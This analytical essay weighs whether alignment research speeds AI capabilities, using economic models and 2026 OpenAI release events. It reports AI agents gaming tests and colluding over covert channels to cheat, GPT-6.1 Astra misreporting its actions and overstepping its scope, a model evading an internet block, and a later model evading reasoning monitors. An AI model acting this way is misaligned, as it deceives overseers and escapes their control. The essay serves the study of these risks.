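### Who gets the computing power

Automation could still favor safety research if developers gave it enough agents. Safety teams are small, so the same number of extra workers makes a bigger difference to them. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 950 others, and adds agents that can do the work of 1,000 people. If safety gets 5 percent of the agents, matching its share of the staff, both kinds of research double. If it gets 12 percent, safety research grows 3.4-fold and other research grows 1.9-fold. This assumes that agents are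 equally useful for both, which is doubtful because the results are not equally easy to check.

In rare published figures, Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12 percent of the computing power used for AI-driven research. The higher share for AI-driven research is mildly encouraging because it suggests that Anthropic is not leaving safety work out of automation, though most of that computing power still went to other work. The company calls the figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

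Safety research does not automatically get a larger share of computing power when a developer restricts other work. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI concluded that computing power naturally flows into other research when its use is restricted.

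### Trustworthy results help both fields

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has argued that making AI research output trustworthy serves both safety and capability. In a study by Chen and colleagues, for example, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Such cheating would also hurt capability research, since a company looking for a faster training algorithm would lose money if its agents presented lucky scores as real improvements.

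Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix this part of the alignment problem, so they are less likely to neglect it. This overlap between safety and commercial interests also means that fixing it would contribute a lot to capabilities. A reliable way of judging research would let people hand over more safety work to AI systems, but Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could also use it as a reward in reinforcement learning and quickly train AI systems to be better researchers. It would probably raise the value of automated capability research at least as much as that of automated safety research, because companies do more capability research.

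### Less time with each model

Better models are more useful to safety researchers, and people often cite this as a reason to think capability progress helps safety. The safety-margin rule represents this effect as k, the share of a capability speed-up that passes through to safety research. *Against racing to AGI* objects that faster capability progress also gives researchers less time to use each model.

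Suppose a model can do three units of safety work a month. It can contribute 36 units to making its successor safe if the successor arrives after 12 months, but only 18 if the successor arrives after six, unless the model is twice as productive. A single advance that brings every later model forward by two months doesn't reduce this contribution, because the intervals between models stay the same length. A lasting increase in the pace shortens every interval, so k should be lower for research that permanently speeds up the field. Proposals to slow automated research would lengthen the intervals. One such proposal, from the think tank IFP, is to move resources away from the riskiest forms of automated research once a set threshold is passed.

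A short interval limits research more when experiments take longer. One processor can complete about 8,800 half-hour training runs in a row in six months, so halving that time would hardly have hindered the agents working on the ten failures. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each test takes five days, only 36 can run in a row in six months. More processors would allow more tests at once, but an agent that needs one result before it can design the next test would still have to wait.

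## How developers respond when safety improves or falls short

How long safety researchers have with each model also depends on how long a developer takes to decide that the next one is safe enough to release. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking functions restricted. Later that month, it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests. If poor alignment delays releases, safety research could bring them forward without making any model more capable. Developers might also respond to better safety methods by spending less on safety, and economic models can help estimate this effect.

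### A restricted release and a canceled one

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems better, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28.

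By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put in this category, and the framework required stronger safeguards before release.

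When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders later. It had also trained the model to resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its automatic monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to security. The safeguards made Astra worse for some customers, but OpenAI's own rules would not have allowed it to release the model without them.

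On September 20, a different OpenAI model, still in training, bypassed a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had further safeguards.

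OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it misreported its actions, and OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. It also sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

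GPT-6.1 Astra improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said. Persistence and staying within limits can easily conflict, because training that rewards an agent for finishing hard tasks can also teach it to work around a refused permission.

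### How much the delay mattered

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. This is only a rough measure of the delay caused by poor alignment, because part of the wait may have come from the training pause that followed an incident with another model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI had only recently resumed that training, after cutting off the models' internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra might also have come out in November regardless, in which case customers missed one version and got the next on time.

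Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the canceled model's base and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. The company also continued to release less powerful models, as its list of releases and the news reports show.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
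| September 22 | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 28 | Canceled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 29 | Released GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October 26 | Released GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The day after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Many customers may therefore have lost little from the delay.

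Better alignment brings a release forward only when alignment is what the developer is waiting for. A release also needs safeguards against misuse and a finished product, so its date is

release date = max(alignment ready, other safeguards ready, product ready).

Suppose a company can't release a model until its alignment work and two other safeguards are ready, in weeks 10, 8 and 6 respectively. A method that finishes the alignment work four weeks sooner brings the release forward by only two weeks, because the company still has to wait for the other safeguards. If those weren't ready until week 12, the method wouldn't change the release date. OpenAI's statements suggest that alignment was the obstacle for GPT-6.1 Astra. But much of the work on GPT-6 Astra was about preventing misuse, and the access controls and monitoring for that take time no matter how well behaved the model is.

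A developer already has a model before releasing it, so an earlier release also doesn't mean that dangerous capabilities arrive earlier. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said OpenAI wants models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A model that doesn't meet the bar for release might still help the company's own researchers.

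Poor alignment can now delay internal use as well. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's staff start using it. This connects alignment to capability research more directly than sales do, because OpenAI's agents already do a large amount of its research. As a hypothetical example, if a new model would make the company's research 10 percent faster and an alignment problem delays its use by five weeks, the company loses about half a week of progress. A method that prevents the problem would save that time. The effect should grow as developers hand over more research to their models.

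Alignment can also be a selling point in itself. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells customers that they "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra’s judgment". OpenAI therefore has a commercial motive to fix the faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Passing the tests

Developers base release decisions on test results, so a method that improves only those results can bring a release forward as much as one that improves the model's behavior in general. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been taking and added decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of runs (48 percent according to the launch page), and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

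However, Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks in simulations. The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, so both findings can be true. They show how much a judgment about alignment depends on which situations the testers thought of.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results raise a similar problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, discusses OpenAI's summary of its findings. According to that summary, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. The summary doesn't show how far OpenAI had fixed that fault, because it compares the new models with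 GPT-6 Astra rather than with the canceled model.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models improve and the situations models face become more demanding. That seems right at least for tests of deception, because a model that recognizes the test can behave differently outside it. Test scores are probably still a reasonable guide to hallucinations or wrong answers to harmless questions.

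### A model of the choice between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that compete to develop a potentially dangerous AI system. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. The results are

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 3 mean a chance of 3/(1 + 3), or 75 percent. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing.

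The parameter θ (theta) measures how much a gain in performance makes safety more expensive. When θ is positive, a stronger system needs more safety spending to remain equally safe. When θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be negative, which could happen if only safe products perform well in the market. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

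Suppose a firm puts 50 units of computing into each activity, A and B are 1, and α and β are 0.5. Its performance is √50, or about 7.1, regardless of θ, but its safety varies a lot with θ.

| θ | Safety odds, s | Chance that the firm avoids a disaster | Chance that two such firms both avoid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 53% |
| 0 | 7.1 | 88% | 77% |
| −0.5 | 18.8 | 95% | 90% |

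The units are arbitrary, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show why research that reduces θ could be worth more than a modest increase in safety spending. With θ at 0.5, the firm would have to raise safety spending from 50 to about 354 units to match the odds it would have if θ were zero.

θ is hard to infer from the releases of 2026. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in OpenAI's tests, better aligned. But OpenAI had also put more work into alignment, including changes to the pretraining data and more careful grading during reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't show that θ is zero or negative. Even with θ at 0.5, a firm that doubles its performance spending and quadruples its safety spending will improve its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 68 percent. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less well aligned, which fits a positive θ for at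 least one kind of performance. This is a single case, though, and different training might have prevented the problem.

Jensen and colleagues distinguish performance that comes from investment, which they model, from performance that depends on how a firm sets up its product. For example, a carmaker can limit a self-driving system to highways or let the same system drive on city streets too, which makes the car more useful but safety more expensive. OpenAI made a similar choice when it restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. Offering them to everyone would have made the product more useful and more dangerous without changing the underlying model.

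In the model, a firm's chance of winning the contest is its performance divided by the total performance of all the firms. If σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and q is the firm's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p),

where winning is worth 1, d is what a disaster costs the firm and r is the price of computing. Spending on performance raises q, while spending on safety raises σ, which benefits competitors too. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to look for *Nash equilibria*, in which no firm can do better by changing only its own spending.

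In the model, a higher price for computing makes identical firms safer only if θ is greater than α/β. As computing gets cheaper over time, firms buy more of it for both safety and performance. With α and β both at 0.5, doubling each kind of spending from 50 to 100 raises the safety odds from 2.7 to 3.2 if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1.5, the same doubling lowers the odds from 0.38 to 0.32, because better performance makes safety more expensive faster than the extra safety spending can offset.

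In the model, subsidizing a careful firm can make a disaster either more or less likely. A large enough subsidy can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because the firm's competitors practically can't compete and it can concentrate on safety, but a small subsidy can raise that probability. Jensen and colleagues call a firm safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidizing a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually helps, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more so often makes things worse.

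Closer competition is a problem when θ is high, because evenly matched firms gain more from being less careful. Jensen and colleagues would then subsidize the more productive firm so that it can be more careful. When θ is low or negative, they find that helping the weaker firm catch up does little harm, since the firms stay safe even when they are close. Whether to help a leading developer or its competitors therefore depends partly on θ, which nobody has measured for systems like Astra.

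### Taking the gain as speed

A driver with better brakes may drive faster, which offsets some of the safety the brakes add. This is called *risk compensation*, and AI developers could do the same. Suppose a company needs to use 40 of its 100 units of computing on safety to meet its standard for release, and a new alignment method reduces that to 20. If the company only wants to meet the standard, it will move the 20 units this frees to performance, and its next model will be more capable but no safer.

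A company that also worries about a disaster should keep some of the gain as safety. A simplified version of Jensen and colleagues' model, which can be solved by hand, shows how much. Two identical firms have 100 units of computing each, with α and β at 0.5 and A and B at 1. If there is a disaster, they lose the prize but nothing more, so d is zero. When θ is also zero, each firm puts 25 units into safety and 75 into performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are then √25, or 5 to 1, so it has a one in six chance of causing one.

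Now suppose safety research doubles A, making every unit of safety spending twice as productive. If the firms kept spending 25 units, their safety odds would rise to 10. But a disaster is now less likely, so another unit of safety spending prevents less harm than before, while a unit spent on performance still helps win the contest. Each firm therefore cuts its safety spending to 17.6 units. The table compares this case with two others: research that removes the trade-off between safety and performance, and research that makes firms believe safety has become cheaper when it hasn't.

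| What changes | Safety spending | Risk before | Risk if spending stayed the same | Risk after firms adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubles | 25 → 17.6 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| θ falls from 0.5 to 0 | 44.9 → 25 | 28.9% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Firms wrongly believe that A has doubled | 25 → 17.6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 19.3% |

The risk in the table is the chance that a given firm causes a disaster. In the first two cases, the firms lose between a fifth and a quarter of the possible reduction in risk, while their systems' performance rises by about 5 percent when A doubles and about 17 percent when the trade-off disappears. Safety research therefore raises capability in this model, although it contributes no technical idea that makes systems stronger.

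A genuine increase in A always reduces the risk in this version of the model. In equilibrium, the safety odds are

s = 2X_p/X_s + 2θ − 1.

Firms therefore spend a smaller share on safety only if s has risen. When safety methods improve, firms can't cut safety spending so much that they end up less safe than before, because the lower s would make safety spending worthwhile again.

In the third case, the firms mistakenly believe that safety has improved, so they cut their safety spending and the risk rises. Jensen and colleagues allow for such mistakes by letting firms disagree about A, and a firm that believes A is high will see less need to invest in safety. Hidden errors in automated alignment research, or misleadingly good scores from models that recognize when they are being tested, could therefore lead a company to spend less on safety or release a model sooner.

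Better safety can also raise total risk if companies use AI much more as a result. The simplified model leaves this out, since it has a single contest and doesn't count how often people use the systems. Let h be the rate of serious failures per task and n the number of tasks, so that the expected number of failures is hn. If safety research lowers the failure rate from h₀ to h₁ and use grows from n₀ to n₁, total failures rise when

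n₁/n₀ > h₀/h₁.

Suppose alignment research halves the failure rate of AI agents, from two failures per million tasks to one. If companies respond by giving their agents 15 million tasks instead of 10 million, the expected number of failures falls from 20 to 15. If they give them 30 million, it rises to 30. Total failures rise only if use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Total harm can rise with less growth in use if companies also give safer agents more dangerous work, such as moving money instead of drafting emails, because each failure then does more damage. But the extra tasks presumably have some value, so a rise in total failures doesn't by itself mean that people are worse off.

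OpenAI's behavior in 2026 offers limited evidence of risk compensation. After the security incidents, it paused training and worked on safeguards, as the models predict a firm will do when it learns it is less safe than it thought. A firm that responds to bad news this way might well relax its precautions after good news. But politicians and the press also criticized OpenAI over the incidents, and it may have been responding to that criticism as much as to the risk.

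The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra looks more like compensation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its alignment results stayed about the same. A company that aimed for a fixed standard of alignment and put everything else into performance would produce this pattern, but so would one that tried hard to improve alignment and failed. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards against hacking, which may hinder some legitimate security research, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026). One wouldn't expect a company that was simply relaxing its safety efforts to do this.

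Competition makes it harder for developers to use a safety gain for extra safety rather than performance. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. It released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. In such a market, a company that uses a gain for extra safety can expect competitors to use theirs for performance.

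### When AI agents respond to prices

AI agents, like firms, can behave in ways that offset a safety measure. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which companies hand over computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use the capacity for the work its owner wants or divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test of its work without solving the problem. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

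An agent diverts capacity until the two uses are equally attractive to it at the margin:

m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Here b is the capacity the agent diverts, ψ (psi) measures how much it values the unauthorized score, b₀ is a constant, and m is the share of profits that companies can expect to keep after a possible common loss. If there is no risk of such a loss, m is 1. If the extra profit is also 2, ψ is 10 and b₀ is 1, the agent diverts four units of capacity.

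Prices can restrain diversion. When agents divert capacity, companies have fewer useful AI services and want to hire fewer people, so wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining AI services more profitable. If the extra profit rises from 2 to 2.5, the agent diverts three units instead of four. But diversion also makes a loss that affects all companies more likely, which lowers the share of profits they can expect to keep, m, without reducing the agent's unauthorized score. With a 10 percent chance of losing half of all output, m falls to 0.95, and the agent that diverted four units now diverts about 4.3. If this second effect is strong enough, the economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

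In Pinter's model, companies can also pay for verification, meaning checks that make diversion less attractive to the agent. Suppose these checks lower ψ from 10 to 6. At the old prices, the agent would cut its diversion from four units to two. But when every company does this, useful AI services become more plentiful, companies compete for workers, and wages rise. If this lowers the extra profit from 2 to 1.8, the agent diverts 2.3 units, so the economy loses part of the benefit. This resembles risk compensation, but it happens without anyone deciding to take more risk.

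In Pinter's model, spending more on verification while keeping the same AI capacity doesn't always make people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces diversion and the risk of a common loss without reducing useful production. Each company has too little reason to make that shift alone, because it is too small to affect the common risk. It would bear the full cost of its restraint and get almost none of the shared benefit.

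OpenAI made a similar shift when it paused training to build better monitoring. But OpenAI is large and its agents had caused the Hugging Face attack, so it could expect to gain more from restraint than the companies in Pinter's model would. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs AI agents at many companies. This controller would consider both the shared losses its agents cause and the lower wages its companies pay when agents divert capacity, so putting more companies under its control could increase or reduce diversion.

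To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to put into the equations. Their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, and the common risk added hardly anything to it. Their pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses. This is weak evidence about real AI agents, because the values are guesses by the same kind of system whose behavior is in question. Estimates based on how often agents exceed their authorized scope in actual use would be more convincing, and developers such as OpenAI already collect some of the data needed through monitoring.

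## Arguments for expanding and for restraining alignment research

Some safety methods have improved AI products or brought releases forward, and people disagree about what this means for how much alignment research there should be. Some want much more, partly because companies have commercial reasons to use the results. Others want less because they think alignment research speeds up dangerous technology or gives too much power to the people who control AI. A third group wants more alignment research together with limits on how quickly AI becomes more capable.

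### Methods that companies will adopt

One argument for expanding alignment research assumes that companies will build more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. On this view, a safety method reduces risk only if developers use it, and they will most readily use one that also improves their products. People who accept this argument therefore look for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which improve a system's performance while making it safer.

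Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the total risk. If a method halves the risk from a model but makes the model slower, perhaps only one will use it, and the total risk falls by 10 percent. If another method cuts the risk by only a fifth but improves the model, all five may use it, and the total falls by 20 percent.

However, companies have good reason to develop the second method themselves. If they would have found it six months later anyway, a donor who pays for it gets only six months of lower risk, and the improved products help fund the next generation of models. The argument works best for methods that companies would want but aren't trying to develop, as may have been true of RLHF in 2017. But the donor would also have caused all of the capability spillover from such a method, since nobody else would have developed it soon.

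### A small field with influential members

Christiano's point that there are too few safety researchers to speed up AI much by accident also supports expansion. One defender of safety research has used rough figures of $600 billion a year for world investment in AI and $0.2 billion for spending on AI safety. With those figures, doubling the safety budget would add 0.03 percent to AI spending. A lasting increase of that size would bring progress forward by about four hours if AI investment doubles every year, progress depends only on investment, and a dollar of safety research does as much for capability as any other dollar spent on AI. If a dollar of safety research does 100 times as much, the speed-up is about two and a half weeks.

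These averages can mislead if a few people in influential positions account for most of the effect. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former member of DeepMind's safety team who later worked at OpenAI, describes how people used safety arguments to justify capability work at three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger GPT models partly because he thought alignment research needed stronger ones. Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because looking things up might make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. After Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to work on alignment directly.

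The essay also criticizes the argument that faster progress now prevents a more sudden jump later. Christiano had used this argument to explain why delaying RLHF would have helped little. According to the essay, people applied it to whichever part of AI they wanted to advance and assumed something else would limit the overall pace. If one group speeds up algorithms because it thinks chips are the limit, and another speeds up chip production because it thinks algorithms are, neither limit will hold for long.

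This is one insider's account, and it includes no estimate of how much later other people would have done the same work. Much of that work was also capability research by the usual definition, since its immediate aim was to build stronger models. The history is good evidence against accepting "it will help safety" as a reason to build stronger models, but it is weaker evidence about research on how to align models that already exist.

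Still, even a small spillover can outweigh what one researcher contributes. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment for the ten years until dangerous systems arrive, so that each contributes ten researcher-years. If one person's work also brings those systems forward by four days, the field loses 1,000 × 4/365, or about 11 researcher-years. Christiano guessed that his own early work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, although he presumably did far more for alignment than an average researcher. By the same calculation, delaying dangerous systems by four days would help about as much as doing alignment research for the whole ten years.

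### Whether there is a separate field to hold back

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026) that "alignment research is simply capabilities research", because it consists of fixing particular faults. He therefore rejects the distinction between the two, which both sides rely on. He was responding to *AI 2040*, which proposes slowing AI development once systems are very capable, using those systems to study alignment, and only then continuing. If Decker is right, a period set aside for alignment makes no sense, and governments couldn't restrain alignment research without restraining AI research in general.

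Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why airplanes crash. They find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections, and move on to the next problem, and they also test for faults before anyone gets hurt. They could make flying saucers safe by the same methods, but only after someone had invented them. Decker argues that people who worried about AI in the 2000s wrongly imagined it as a discrete program with goals rather than a product of machine learning. He also thinks training a model to write working code and training it not to kill people are basically the same task, so "an aligned AI is simply a capable one".

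The experiments on safety training don't support this last claim. Training on curt refusals made one reasoning model much safer and roughly halved its accuracy. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less well aligned. Safety and capability research share many techniques, but a model's safety and capability can move in opposite directions. Safety work on older machines was also sometimes separate from work on their capabilities. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, which tries to quantify a scale of difficulty proposed by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, notes that people used effective steam engines for a long time while the engines kept exploding. Work on preventing the explosions had its own style and pace.

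Decker's point about needing real systems is stronger, but it isn't much of an objection to *AI 2040*. A reader replying to Decker pointed out that the plan slows development only after capable systems exist, so researchers would have real systems to study. The same reader argued that training a model to behave well leaves it uncertain whether the training changed the model's goals or taught it what its trainers expect to see.

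Scott Alexander developed this second objection on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether Decker's method would work on Decker. In Alexander's story, slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. When he asks whether the copies might revolt, they answer that beatings have solved every problem so far and will solve new ones as they appear. When he suggests that people might obey only while they are weak, a demon beats him for that too and considers the matter settled.

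The story shows that good behavior under supervision can have two explanations, and that more of the same training may not reveal which is right. It doesn't settle the question for AI, because a person already wants to be free before the first beating. Alexander asks whether AI systems are more like airplanes or people, and turns to the Hugging Face attack for evidence. In June 2026, some OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and shut it down without understanding it. In July, the agents found a better way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them formed a shared message board, realized that some of their test questions were impossible, and worked together on a way to cheat.

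The agents found another way to communicate after OpenAI blocked the first. Metal fatigue in an engine doesn't adapt to inspections in this way, which makes the comparison with ordinary engineering faults less convincing. Aviation also had to go beyond routine fixes in 2001, when attackers exploited security rules written for hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate. On the other hand, the agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from wanting to overthrow anyone. OpenAI's response also had some success of the kind Decker expects. GPT-6 Astra left the decoy targets alone in the company's later test, although the UK AI Security Institute's simulations were less reassuring.

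### Safety that the market supplies

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also written a textbook on neural networks, made an early case for restraint in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" and compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so those systems made nuclear arsenals possible. Similarly, he thought AI would have remained a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to repeat racial slurs soon after its release in 2016.

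At that point, Nielsen described a dilemma rather than opposing the work. Alignment research might be the only route to safe systems, but it also brought dangerous ones closer. He takes a firmer view in *ASI existential risk* (2025), which argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be dangerous even if it did what people told it to. Such systems would speed up science, which might reveal a cheap and simple way to kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the *vulnerable world hypothesis*.

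Nielsen thinks aligning one system does little about this danger because other people can build or modify another. Armed forces and some companies and open-source groups will want systems without the usual restrictions, and restrictions are easy to remove from a model anyone can download. He cites a team including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

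*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) calls most technical alignment work "market-supplied safety". Markets supply safety well when a fault hurts customers immediately and everyone can see who caused it. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, partly because crashes are so expensive for airlines and manufacturers. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen counts chatbots that insult users among the problems markets handle well, and the spread of dangerous knowledge among those they handle badly.

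He therefore argues that people should work on governance, defenses against dangerous technologies, or a slowdown. Companies will pay for practical alignment work anyway, he reasons, so another person doing it adds little safety and helps AI develop faster. He judges projects by whether they make AI companies more powerful or build capacity elsewhere in society. He compares aligning a powerful system to making matches safe. Societies deal with fire mainly by changing everything around the match, and the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014.

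Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, objected that one superintelligent system might dominate the world. That system's goals would then matter more than anything else, so alignment would be the aim after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of making AI safe, and a part that the market supplies well. He thinks alignment work has probably brought a superintelligent system closer while making it less likely that a single system will dominate.

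A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *ASI existential risk* argued against dropping alignment research while companies in the United States and China are racing, because it is "the only organized effort aimed at making the outcome human-friendly". Another commenter suggested aligning AI to a principle of not developing technologies faster than human institutions can handle them. That would help if the careful system were the only one, but otherwise Nielsen's point about other developers applies.

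By Nielsen's criteria, though, the market doesn't supply every kind of alignment research. Customers notice at once when a model is rude or invents a legal case, but they can't tell when it is hiding its goals, and if it later acted on those goals, most of the harm would fall on other people. In these respects, hidden deception is more like asbestos than a plane crash. Nielsen's argument is therefore much stronger against donors paying for better-behaved chatbots than against donors paying for research on hidden deception.

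### Control in the wrong hands

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to become a professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, wants to go further than Nielsen. In 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he would like to "halt the research enterprise" of aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Casper puts the probability of doom from AI at 5 to 10 percent. He worries relatively little about a rogue superintelligence, and more that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI while the public becomes weak and dependent. He also supports a pause in AI development, and has come to think that poor governance may hold back AI safety more than a lack of technical tools does.

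Casper objects to a particular aim, and still spends about half his time on technical safety work. His main technical project is to make safeguards for open models that survive attempts to train them away, the method Esvelt's team used. Shapira, who also favors a pause, replied that he already has enough trouble persuading people that alignment teams do too little, without adding that those teams do harm. This is a fair complaint about campaigning, but it doesn't address whether Casper is right.

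*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that alignment can reduce the risk of a takeover by AI while increasing the risk of a takeover by people. A general AI system with the wrong goals might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. But a system that reliably does what its operators want gives them more power than any existing technology could. They could use it to set up a dictatorship, for example, which they couldn't do with a system that ignored their instructions.

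A simple formula shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let a be the probability that very powerful systems are aligned with their operators, t the risk of catastrophe if they aren't, and m the risk of catastrophic misuse if they are. The total risk is

(1 − a)t + am.

Raising a reduces the total only if t is larger than m. The figures in the table are invented.

| Risk if misaligned, t | Misuse risk if aligned, m | Total risk when a is 50% | Total risk when a is 70% |
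|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 3.6% |

Someone who expects the first row to be roughly right should want more alignment research, while someone who expects the second should oppose it. In the third row, better governance cuts the second row's misuse risk from 15 to 3 percent, which makes alignment slightly helpful again. Governance and alignment are complements in this formula because increasing a helps more when m is lower.

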